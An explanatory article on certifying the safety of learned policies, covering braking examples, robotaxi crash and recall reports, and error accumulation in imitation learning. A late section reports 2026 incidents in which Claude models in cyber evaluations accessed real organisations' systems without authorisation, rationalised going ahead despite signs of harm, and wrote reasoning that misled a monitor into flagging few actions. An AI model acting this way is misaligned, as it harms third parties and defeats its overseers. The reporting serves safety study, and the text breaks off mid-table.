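# Safety of learned policies when wrong predictions trigger unsafe actions: what hold-out tests and sensitivity analysis can and cannot show

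## States, actions and what it means to certify a policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Engineers can write the rule by hand, as they can for a thermostat or an autopilot. A learned policy comes from a training procedure that adjusts the parameters of a model, often a neural network, until its outputs fit the examples or earn the rewards that the developers supplied. Researchers and companies build learned policies to drive cars, move robot arms and recommend medical treatment. In all of these uses, a bad action can hurt someone, and the action usually depends on a prediction that could be wrong.

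People who build or regulate such systems therefore want evidence that a policy is safe before it acts in the world. Two common kinds are hold-out testing, which measures a model's errors on data not used to train it, and sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. What either method can show depends on what "safe" means. Defining it requires some terms from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error.

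### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving toward a stationary obstacle on a straight, dry road. Its state s is a description of the situation at one moment, detailed enough to predict what would happen next under each action. Here, the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second are enough. The action a is how hard the car brakes, from 0 (coasting, with drag ignored) to 8 metres per second squared. The state-action space is the set of all pairs of a state and an action available in that state.

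The car makes ten decisions a second, and between decisions it moves from one state to the next according to the transition s' = f(s,a), which is set by the physics. A single decision makes very little difference. From 50 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a tenth of a second of coasting leads to 48 m at 20 m/s, while full braking for the same time leads to 48.04 m at 19.2 m/s.

"Complete enough" is a demanding condition. According to Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the road may be wet, d and v are no longer sufficient, and the state must also include tyre grip. If the obstacle is a cyclist, it must include her speed. A real car also has no direct access to its state, only to a camera image and some radar returns. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* classes these as an observation,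 a partial description of the state that may omit information. The same guide warns that the field's notation often uses s where the symbol for the observation would be correct, so a formula can look as if the policy has the true state when it has only an observation.

The policy itself is a = π(s). A crude handwritten one would be "brake fully below 30 m, otherwise coast". A learned π may contain millions of parameters, but it still takes in a state and returns an action. (Some policies draw the action at random from a distribution, which changes little in what follows.) The actions need not be pedal positions. In an exercise on driving, Sutton and Barto ask whether the actions are pedal and steering movements, tyre torques, muscle twitches or choices of where to go. The designer has to choose, and the choice determines what is part of the policy and what is part of its environment.

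Running the policy from a starting state s₀ produces a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, called a rollout. The number of decisions in a rollout is the horizon, T. Twenty seconds of driving at ten decisions a second gives T = 200. The car operates in closed loop, meaning that the policy's actions determine the states it faces next. If the car brakes gently at 40 m, it will be moving faster at 30 m than if it had braked hard, and the policy must then choose an action for that higher speed.

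### Crashed, and bound to crash

The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states with d ≤ 0. In other fields, the boundary is less obvious. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) gives an example from aviation in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Aircraft this close need not have collided, but the people who wrote the requirement decided to count this distance as unsafe.

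A car 24 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s has not yet hit anything, but its shortest stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. Under full braking it will hit the obstacle about two seconds later at 4 m/s, and gentler braking makes the impact worse. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives a more extreme example, a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so these states barely extend beyond the obstacle at walking pace but extend 100 m from it at 40 m/s.

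A safe state is one from which some policy can permanently avoid the unsafe set. This depends on the physics and the available actions, not on which policy is in use. Whether a given policy is safe is a separate question. At 26 m and 20 m/s the car is in a safe state, because full braking stops it with a metre to spare. The handwritten policy above would brake there. A policy that coasts for another tenth of a second puts the car at 24 m, where it can no longer stop in time. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call such a step a fault. They use "fail states" for what is called the unsafe set here, and "unsafe" for any state from which no policy can guarantee avoiding that set.

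When the states are finite in number, there is a mechanical way to sort them. Give every state in the unsafe set the value 1 and every other state the value 0. Then update each state repeatedly by the rule

V(s) ← min over actions a of [ max over possible next states s' of V(s') ]

while the states in the unsafe set keep their 1. The maximum is there because an action may have several possible outcomes, of which the worst one counts. The minimum is there because the policy may choose its best action. The 1s spread backward from the collisions to the states that lead unavoidably into them, and once nothing changes any more, the states still at 0 are the safe ones. For real vehicles this is much harder than it sounds. Cars can swerve, so the direction of motion matters as well as the speed. A small aircraft that flies into a cave of narrow corridors may be lost long before it comes near a wall,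 and then so is every earlier state from which it could not avoid the cave. LaValle knew of no practical way to determine accurately whether a given state belongs to the region.

### Where predictions enter

The toy car has exact values for d and v, and its obstacle does not move. Without these simplifications, the policy has to rely on predictions.

Perception is the first step, in which the system uses a camera image to estimate distance and speed and to judge whether there is an obstacle. The Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Safety* describes a delivery robot that goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. Possible causes include a wrong output from the pedestrian-detection model, a bug in the speed controller or a fault in the brakes.

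Suppose the system correctly identifies the obstacle as a van that has just started to pull away. Whether the car needs to brake now depends on where the van will be in two seconds, which the system has to forecast. Some systems go further and learn the whole transition function f from data, then use the learned model to search for good actions.

Other policies estimate the value of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. The action value Q(s,a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. It can combine quite different concerns. In an aircraft collision-avoidance example from the textbook chapter *Policy Validation* (Kochenderfer et al., 2022), the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each change in the advice to the pilot. An error in an estimated value there could come from either the collision risk or the changes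 in advice.

Direct imitation skips these steps. Developers record expert drivers, train a model to predict how hard the expert would brake in each situation, and have the car brake that hard, so the prediction is the action. Real systems mix these designs, and an imitating policy still depends on the perception system that supplies its inputs.

### What a certificate claims

Certifying a policy means showing, under stated assumptions, that it stays out of the unsafe set. This claim has a stronger and a weaker version, which people often confuse.

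The stronger claim is that no rollout from any permitted starting state, under any permitted disturbance, ever enters the unsafe set, so a single counterexample refutes it. Making this claim requires specifying the set of permitted starting states and the set of permitted disturbances. A disturbance is anything that affects the transition and that the policy does not control, such as a gust, a patch of oil or a pedestrian stepping out.

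The weaker claim puts a bound on the probability of failure:

Pr(the rollout enters the unsafe set within T decisions) ≤ δ

where δ might be one in a million. This needs more than a list of permitted disturbances, because someone has to say how likely each of them is. Corso and colleagues write the failure probability as an average: score a rollout 1 if it violates the safety requirement and 0 if it does not, and take the expected score under the assumed distribution of disturbances. One collision does not refute a claim of this sort, though several in a short time would make it hard to believe.

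*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke and colleagues, 2021) adds a level below these two, at which the design only encourages the system to respect its constraints. This may well make a policy better behaved, but it certifies nothing. The paper's probabilistic level attaches the probability to each constraint at each time step. A policy that satisfies a constraint with probability 0.9999 at every decision can therefore have as much as a 2% chance of at least one violation over 200 decisions. A bound is close to meaningless unless it is clear whether it applies per decision, per trip or per year.

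A certificate that covers every disturbance is stronger than a probabilistic one, but it is not always preferable. Those disturbances include a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van five metres ahead, and at 20 m/s no policy can stop the car in time. The stronger certificate therefore requires either assuming that this never happens or keeping the car slow near parked vans. A probabilistic certificate can account for how often it happens, if that frequency is known.

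A certificate covers a policy together with an environment. As Corso and colleagues point out, the requirement not to hit pedestrians is partly about pedestrians, so testing has to cover the combined system. The chapter *Safety* adds that a formally proven system can still have an accident if the proof relies on wrong assumptions about the environment or the formal model leaves out some behaviour.

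Hold-out testing is one of the two common kinds of evidence. Developers set aside part of their recorded data before training, then run the finished model on that part and report the average loss. Loss measures the gap between predicted and true values. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives the squared difference as an example.

Sensitivity analysis measures how far an output moves when an analyst changes one or more inputs or parameters from their reference values, called the nominal point. For instance, Kochenderfer and colleagues optimised their aircraft policy for a vertical acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and then recomputed the collision risk with limits of 0.25 and 1.25 m/s².

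### Why nobody tests every state

Even a modest description of the braking problem has too many states to test them all. Suppose it uses ten variables: the car's distance, speed, heading and position in the lane, the obstacle's speed and direction, and the road's grip, slope, curvature and visibility. If each variable can take 100 values, there are 100^10, or 10^20, states. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take 10^14 seconds, or about three million years. Trying 100 braking levels in each state would raise this to about 300 million years, as would adding an eleventh variable instead.

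Even this grid understates the number of possible inputs, because it leaves out everything between the grid points and assumes that someone has already reduced the scene to ten numbers. A policy that works directly from a camera has a far larger input space. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has roughly 10^24,000 possible versions. If disturbances can occur at every step, testing has to consider whole sequences of events, and the number of sequences multiplies with each decision. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that in applications such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, the space of outcomes is so large that training samples cannot achieve even mild coverage of it.

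Full coverage is still possible, because a proof can cover every state without visiting each one. Suppose the toy car coasts if, after another tenth of a second of coasting, its distance d to the obstacle would still exceed the stopping distance v²/16, and otherwise brakes fully. The car coasts only when doing so leaves the margin, d − v²/16, positive. Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, since the distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore keeps one and never reaches the obstacle. This argument covers infinitely many states and any horizon, but it assumes a braking deceleration of 8 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the argument no longer applies.

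Verification can also be made faster by ignoring states that the policy never reaches. Schmalz and Jain note that verifying a policy from a given start requires checking at least the states that can occur while it runs, which may be a small fraction of the total. Their algorithm tries to prove an initial policy safe and changes it only where it runs into unsafe states, so it is quick when a safe policy is close to the initial one.

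The classic large-scale demonstration comes from computer hardware. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) checked models of simple processor circuits with far too many states to list. It stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams, graphs that branch on one bit at a time and share any part that recurs, so a compact diagram can represent a huge number of states. A circuit with 8-bit registers took about 22 minutes to check on a workstation of the day, and the largest circuit tried, with 12-bit registers, had around 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. The method worked because the circuits were regular. Only a fixed number of signals passed from each bit position to the next, so the diagram grew in proportion to the number of bits while the number of states grew exponentially. Burch and colleagues say the diagram would quickly have become unmanageable if the circuit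 had been able to multiply.

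## From a wrong prediction to an unsafe action

The proof that the toy car never reaches the obstacle assumed that the distance was known exactly, but a predicted distance is nearly always slightly wrong. Most of these errors do no damage, because several other things have to happen before an error leads to an injury.

A prediction error is a difference between the predicted value and the true one. It changes the policy's action only if the policy would have acted differently on the true value. The changed action is a fault only if the next state is no longer safe. Harm is the injury or damage that may follow a fault. Misjudging the distance to a faraway van by 10 m usually does not change how a car drives, and a car that brakes a little late may still have enough room to stop. A fault can also occur without harm, for instance when a car is too close to stop behind a van but the van pulls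 away in time.

A policy can also be unsafe when its predictions are perfect. For example, a policy that starts braking 20 m from an obstacle, whatever its speed, will crash at 20 m/s.

### Two predictors and one obstacle

Suppose the toy car is again travelling at 20 m/s, with a stopping distance of 25 m, and covers 2 m between decisions. Its policy brakes fully when the predicted gap to the obstacle is 27 m or less and otherwise coasts. This threshold is the stopping distance plus the 2 m the car covers before it can next brake, so the car always stops in time if its predictions are exact. The threshold is the policy's decision boundary, the value at which its action switches.

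Predictor A is 10 m off at every gap above 60 m and exact below that. Predictor B is exact except at gaps of 20 to 30 m, where its output is 3 m too large. On test frames spread evenly over gaps from 0 to 100 m, A is wrong on 40% of frames, for a mean error of 4 m, and B is wrong on 10%, for a mean error of 0.3 m. By mean error, B looks about thirteen times as good.

Now let the car approach the obstacle, with decisions at true gaps of 29, 27, 25 and 23 m.

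| True gap | With predictor A | With predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 29 m | predicts 29 m, coasts | predicts 32 m, coasts |
| 27 m | predicts 27 m, brakes | predicts 30 m, coasts |
| 25 m | already braking | predicts 28 m, coasts |
| 23 m | already braking | predicts 26 m, brakes |

With A, the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle. A's errors are large, but they occur only where the car should coast. When the true gap is above 60 m, even a prediction that is 10 m too small is above 50 m, which is far from the boundary.

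With B, the car brakes at 23 m and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 23) = √32, or about 5.7 m/s. The error at 29 m does not change the action, because the car would have coasted on the true value too. The same 3 m error at 27 m does change the action, and this is the fault, because the car then reaches 25 m, where even full braking stops it only as it touches the obstacle. The state at 25 m is already unsafe, so coasting again there is not a second fault, but it raises the impact speed from zero to 5.7 m/s. If the car starts from slightly different gaps, it still crashes with B, first braking somewhere between 22 and 24 m and hitting the obstacle at between 4 and 7 m/s.

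The last decision before the crash was correct, so examining only that decision would reveal nothing to repair. Schmalz and Jain describe a testing method, developed by Jain and colleagues, that works back along the whole run. For each run of a learned policy that ends in failure, the method determines whether a safe policy still existed at the states along the way. In B's run, it would pass over the decisions at 23 m and 25 m and identify the one at 27 m as the one to repair.

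Mean error ranks the two predictors in the wrong order because it weights every frame equally. It also ignores the direction of an error. If B's output were 3 m too small instead of too large, its mean error would still be 0.3 m, but the car would brake early and stop with 3 to 5 m to spare. The effect of an error also depends on the car's speed. At 15 m/s the stopping distance is only about 14 m, so B's original error would still delay the braking but would not cause a fault, because the car would stop at least 8 m from the obstacle.

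Braking early looks harmless here only because the toy world has no traffic behind the car. According to a chronology that Zoox, a robotaxi company, filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), one of its test cars braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas in April 2024. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. A designer who shifts every prediction in the "cautious" direction may therefore prevent one kind of collision but cause another.

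### How much room a state leaves

From 60 m, the toy car can coast through 17 decisions and still stop in time. From 29 m it can coast through one, and from 27 m through none. This count measures how much room for error a state leaves, regardless of the predictor's average accuracy.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, build a general version of this count. They define the criticality of a moment as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace the policy's own for the next n decisions. In the table-tennis game Pong, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away, but a wrong move when the ball is close loses the point. The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take while the loss stays, with high confidence, within a tolerance the user chooses. In tests of a trained agent on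 the Atari game Beamrider, the lowest 5% of safety margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. They suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of the losses.

That inference is a little optimistic, since the supervisor would have to recognise the right action and take it in time. Random actions are also a mild test. In the toy car, a randomly chosen braking level would average half of full braking, whereas B's error is in the same direction at every decision and produces no braking at all. Measuring criticality properly requires many simulated continuations, so for live use Grushin and colleagues substitute a quick indicator that they calculate from the agent's observations. If the observation is wrong, the indicator can be wrong too. With predictor B, the car at 27 m would receive the safety margin of a car at 30 m, and the warning would come late for the same reason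 as the braking.

A 2025 software recall shows the same dependence on speed in a real vehicle. On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, without injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covered 270 vehicles, describes another car edging out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopping. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the lane, plan the robotaxi's path accordingly, and then be unable to respond in time. Zoox concluded from simulation and analysis that the danger arose only above 40 mph. Before fixing the software, it resumed driverless service in areas where the maximum speed was lower. By the toy car's figures, stopping takes about 20 m from 40 mph and 11 m from 30 mph, so the robotaxi could plausibly recover from the same mistake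 at the lower speed.

### A frontal impact classed as a side impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green, and a pedestrian started to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses investigation reports commissioned by Cruise, including an engineering analysis by the firm Exponent, to reconstruct what happened next.

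The robotaxi's software predicted that the pedestrian would be out of its lane before the car reached her, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in the lane. The prediction was correct, but Koopman thinks the car may have broken California's traffic rules, which require drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The pedestrian then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for collisions between two other road users.

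The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph. About a second later the robotaxi's software stopped tracking her reliably, and about a second after that she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Koopman, citing Exponent, writes that braking at that moment would have avoided any contact. Instead, the robotaxi sped up slightly, sent its first braking command half a second later, and hit her at 18.6 mph. In the statement it published with the reports, Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her". That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's braking analysis, unless Cruise meant that the collision was unavoidable for that software.

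The next fault is a much clearer case of one wrong prediction causing a failure. The front bumper had hit the pedestrian, but the collision-detection system classified the impact as coming from the side, because the car's own body largely hid her from its laser sensors at the time. According to Cruise, this classification led the car to pull over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in that lane. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath it, and moved off about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs caused a wheel to slip, and the software detected the slip and slowed the car to a halt. Otherwise, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet.

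A safety requirement limited to "do not hit a pedestrian" does not help judge the second movement, because the car had already violated it. The unsafe set must also include moving with a person under the car. By that standard, the stationary car was in a safe state, since it needed only to stay where it was. There was no tight margin like the one that makes predictor B fail. The classifier also could not be slightly wrong, because its output was a category and that category determined the manoeuvre.

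Besides better classification, Koopman's account suggests a rule that the car must wait after an impact if it has just lost track of a pedestrian near a collision. The software had tracked a pedestrian a few seconds earlier, lost her beside a collision, and then registered an impact to the car itself. The side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Koopman argues that this history should have kept the car stationary until remote staff had reviewed the situation. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting for their review would have prevented the dragging even with the wrong label.

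Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a similar hazard, in which a stopped or barely moving Zoox vehicle could, in rare cases, set off again without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. Zoox considered such a loss of tracking highly unlikely while the vehicle was in motion. The company also pointed to a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but that system would not cover someone who fell beside the car without being hit by it.

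### Two cars and one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

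Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) gives the cause as an incorrect prediction of how the towed pickup would move. The pickup was at a persistent angle to the tow truck and was not following in its track. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect.

Waymo called encounters with such a configuration "exceptionally rare". That may well be right, but how often a car meets the situation is separate from how likely it is to fail once it does. Suppose one journey in a million ends in this collision. If the cars failed independently, the chance that two given journeys would both end this way would be one in a trillion. But these cars ran the same software and met the same truck, so after the first collision the second required little more than another Waymo car on the same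 road. Human drivers make mistakes too, but they do not all share the same ones. Shared failures matter a great deal for any statistical argument that treats each journey as an independent trial.

Other recalls show that the same defect can come closer to causing harm in some cases than in others. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. In some of these cases, a car could stop in front of the oncoming lane, and the outcome then depended on whether an approaching driver noticed it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (July 2026) covers 105 robotaxis whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Driving into the smoke is an error that also makes the car's next predictions harder.

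### Models that treated real systems as simulated

In most of these road incidents, a correct prediction would probably have led to a safer action. Several incidents with language models in 2026 are harder to classify. Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computers by giving them a fictional target and a hidden piece of data to retrieve from it. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration, and in a few runs they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

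Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed this mainly to a false belief that everything within reach was part of the exercise. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, Anthropic revised that judgement and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written. The new assessment identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence selectively in favour of carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

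The researchers tested these explanations by stopping a recorded run at a chosen point, editing the evidence given to the model and rerunning it from there. This is a good test because it changes the prediction and measures whether the action changes with it. The results differed between models.

When the researchers asked, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also stated that it had authorisation. Adding evidence that the company was real barely reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against the target, from 69% to about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the share to about 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading data, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The wrong prediction that mattered was therefore about permission. Anthropic still rightly calls the attack reckless,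 because the model's reasoning raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. All four runs in this incident mistook the same company for the fictional target, much as the two Waymo cars misjudged the same pickup.

An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped. This was partly luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. It stopped every time when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when they inserted the opposite statement. The wrong prediction therefore seems to have controlled the action, but it was not an innocent mistake. Separate copies of the model, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, judged 66% of them to indicate the real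 internet, while the model in the run had put the figure at 31%.

Claude Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, extra signs that the target was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of them.

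Those results suggest that the model stops only when it is nearly certain of harm, which is a very bad place for the decision boundary. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% probability that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that harming a real organisation is 1,000 times as bad as solving the exercise is good. Going ahead is then justified only if the probability that the target is real is below about 0.1%. Even a sincere estimate of 1% would have been a reason to stop, so a mistaken prediction cannot explain the whole failure.

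Mythos 5's prediction influenced its actions, but pursuing the task also seems to have made the prediction worse. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. Later in the run this fell almost to zero, although the evidence had not become weaker. In the braking example, by contrast, the error in the predicted gap exists before the car acts on it.

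There are reasons for caution about these results. The edited replays started partway through a run, with the model's earlier misconduct still in its context, which may have encouraged further misconduct. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Some outside evidence comes from a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly,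 it said that doing so would harm real people. Its answers may not reflect what drove its actions, but they show that it could make the right prediction and attack anyway. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

The available actions also affected what the models did. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. In a fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task after making its own target unreachable. The command failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried seven more times during the run while also breaking into a third party's machine.

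Mythos 5's wrong prediction could also mislead a system meant to catch it. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

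## How errors accumulate when actions choose the next state

In the braking example, one wrong prediction was enough to cause a crash. On a longer drive, small errors can also accumulate. Suppose developers train a steering policy on recordings of drivers who kept close to the middle of the lane. If the policy steers a little too far left, the next camera image shows the road from a position those drivers rarely occupied. Its training data has few examples from that position, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift further left.

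Distribution shift, a difference between the states in the data and the states the policy meets in use, often has an outside cause such as snow or a new city. Here the policy causes it, so it can happen even on the road where the developers made their recordings. The shift can also involve other people. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, study household robots whose help changes what their users do next, a change that a fixed set of recordings cannot capture.

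The steering policy is an example of behaviour cloning, the direct imitation of an expert's recorded actions. Most of the theory of accumulating errors concerns behaviour cloning, because the expert provides a clear standard of comparison.

### One mistake in a thousand

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from such errors can grow with the square of the horizon T. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the expert's states, averaged over the T steps of a rollout, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and incurs the full penalty of 1 at every remaining step.

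Until its first mistake, the policy has taken the same actions as the expert and so has met the same states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate on the expert's states at that step. A first mistake at step t spoils at most T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself. Adding up the steps gives

extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂(T − 1) + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = εT²

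because the individual error rates average ε and so sum to εT. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is only about εT²/2. The full εT² arises when all the errors fall on the first step, where a mistake then has probability εT and spoils the entire run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem and note that quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so no better bound holds in general.

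With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, a policy with 99.9% test accuracy would make one mistake per run on average if the car always stayed in the expert's states. If the car cannot recover from a mistake, the probability that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Summing this over the run gives an expected 368 steps off course, or about 37 seconds. Roughly 37% of runs contain no mistake, and the others spend an average of 582 steps off course. Over a run half as long, the expected time off course is 107 steps, so doubling the horizon more than triples it.

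The bound is useless with these numbers, because εT² is 1,000 and the run has only 1,000 steps. It is informative at ε = 0.0001, where it limits the steps off course to 100 and the true figure is about 48.

Assuming no recovery is too pessimistic for a car that has drifted 20 cm from the middle of its lane, but it is about right for a car that has crashed. For safety, it may make more sense to count each run that contains a crash as one failure, no matter how early the crash happens. The same argument then gives a bound of εT on the extra probability of crashing. In the example, εT is 1, so the bound again excludes no possible value.

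Lecture slides from the University of Toronto rule out two ordinary explanations for this effect in Ross and Bagnell's experiments. The model was not too simple, because a linear policy could do the task well, and it had not memorised its training data, because its error on held-out data was close to its training error.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

If the trouble is that the policy reaches states the expert never showed it, one remedy is to ask the expert about those states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds:

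1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

In one test, a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart drove on a track floating in space, so it could fall off. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which collected one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned policy's data had no examples of Mario stuck against one. The cloned policy often got stuck this way, whereas the policies trained with DAgger eventually learned to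 get free.

DAgger also changes the bound. Let ε now be the error rate on the states that the learned policy itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert takes over after t steps in one run and after t − 1 steps in another. The two runs differ by a single decision, which adds at most u, and only when the policy disagrees with the expert. Summing over all T steps gives an extra cost of at most uTε. If the expert can always repair a mistake within about five steps, u is about 5, and with the earlier numbers the bound on extra cost falls from 1,000 units to about 5.

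The two values of ε are measured on different sets of states, though. DAgger's set is wider and includes some unusual states, so a model that reaches 0.001 on expert data may not reach it there. The guarantee also requires many rounds, and the number grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The bigger limitation for safety is how large u can be. After a fault, not even an expert can keep the toy car from crashing, so u can be as large as the whole remaining cost of the run, and the bound is no better than before. DAgger can still make the fault rarer by collecting the expert's label at 27 m, where the choice of action still matters. But it has to run an unfinished policy to find which states need labels, so using it for a real car requires a simulator or a driver ready to take over.

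### How the dynamics shrink or magnify an error

So far an action has been either right or wrong. A steering angle or a braking force is usually a little wrong, and what matters is whether the resulting deviation dies out. Let x be the car's distance in metres from the path the expert would have taken, and suppose every decision adds a fresh error of 1 cm:

x' = ax + 0.01

The number a describes what happens to the deviation already there. Starting from x = 0, after 50 steps:

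| a | Effect on an existing deviation | Deviation after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | shrinks by 10% a step | about 0.1 m |
| 1 | stays the same | 0.5 m |
| 1.1 | grows by 10% a step | about 11.6 m |

Each step adds 1 cm of new error in all three cases, so a test that measures only this error gives them the same score. At a = 0.9, the deviation levels off once the system removes as much per step as the new error adds. At a = 1.1, the 1 cm error from the first step alone grows to more than a metre by the end.

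Greater accuracy also gives little protection against this kind of growth. At a = 1.1, a deviation of one thousandth of a millimetre grows to a metre in about 145 steps, or under 15 seconds. Making the starting deviation ten times smaller delays this by only 24 steps.

A learned policy can make errors grow even in a system that would settle down by itself, because a depends on the policy as well as the machine. Suppose deviations shrink to 0.9 of their size at each step when nobody intervenes, and the policy responds to each deviation x with a correction of 0.2x in the wrong direction. Then a = 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so deviations grow at each step instead of shrinking.

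### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitation can produce this failure. In their setting, states and actions are lists of real numbers, and the learner receives recordings of an expert but does not know the transition function and cannot experiment. They assume that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both when the system runs without control and when the expert controls it, which is a very strong kind of stability. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic.

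Even so, they construct a family of problems in which enough data can make the error on the expert's states small, while the error in operation is larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05ᵀ over T steps, up to a ceiling. For 200 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000. The result covers every learning method that returns a smooth policy whose action depends only on the current state, apart from random noise that is the same in all states. Switching from behaviour cloning to reinforcement learning on the same recordings therefore does not help.

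The core of the proof is a pair of systems, described here for one choice of the parameter in the proof's construction. The state has two components, x and y, and the policy sets two inputs, p and q.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
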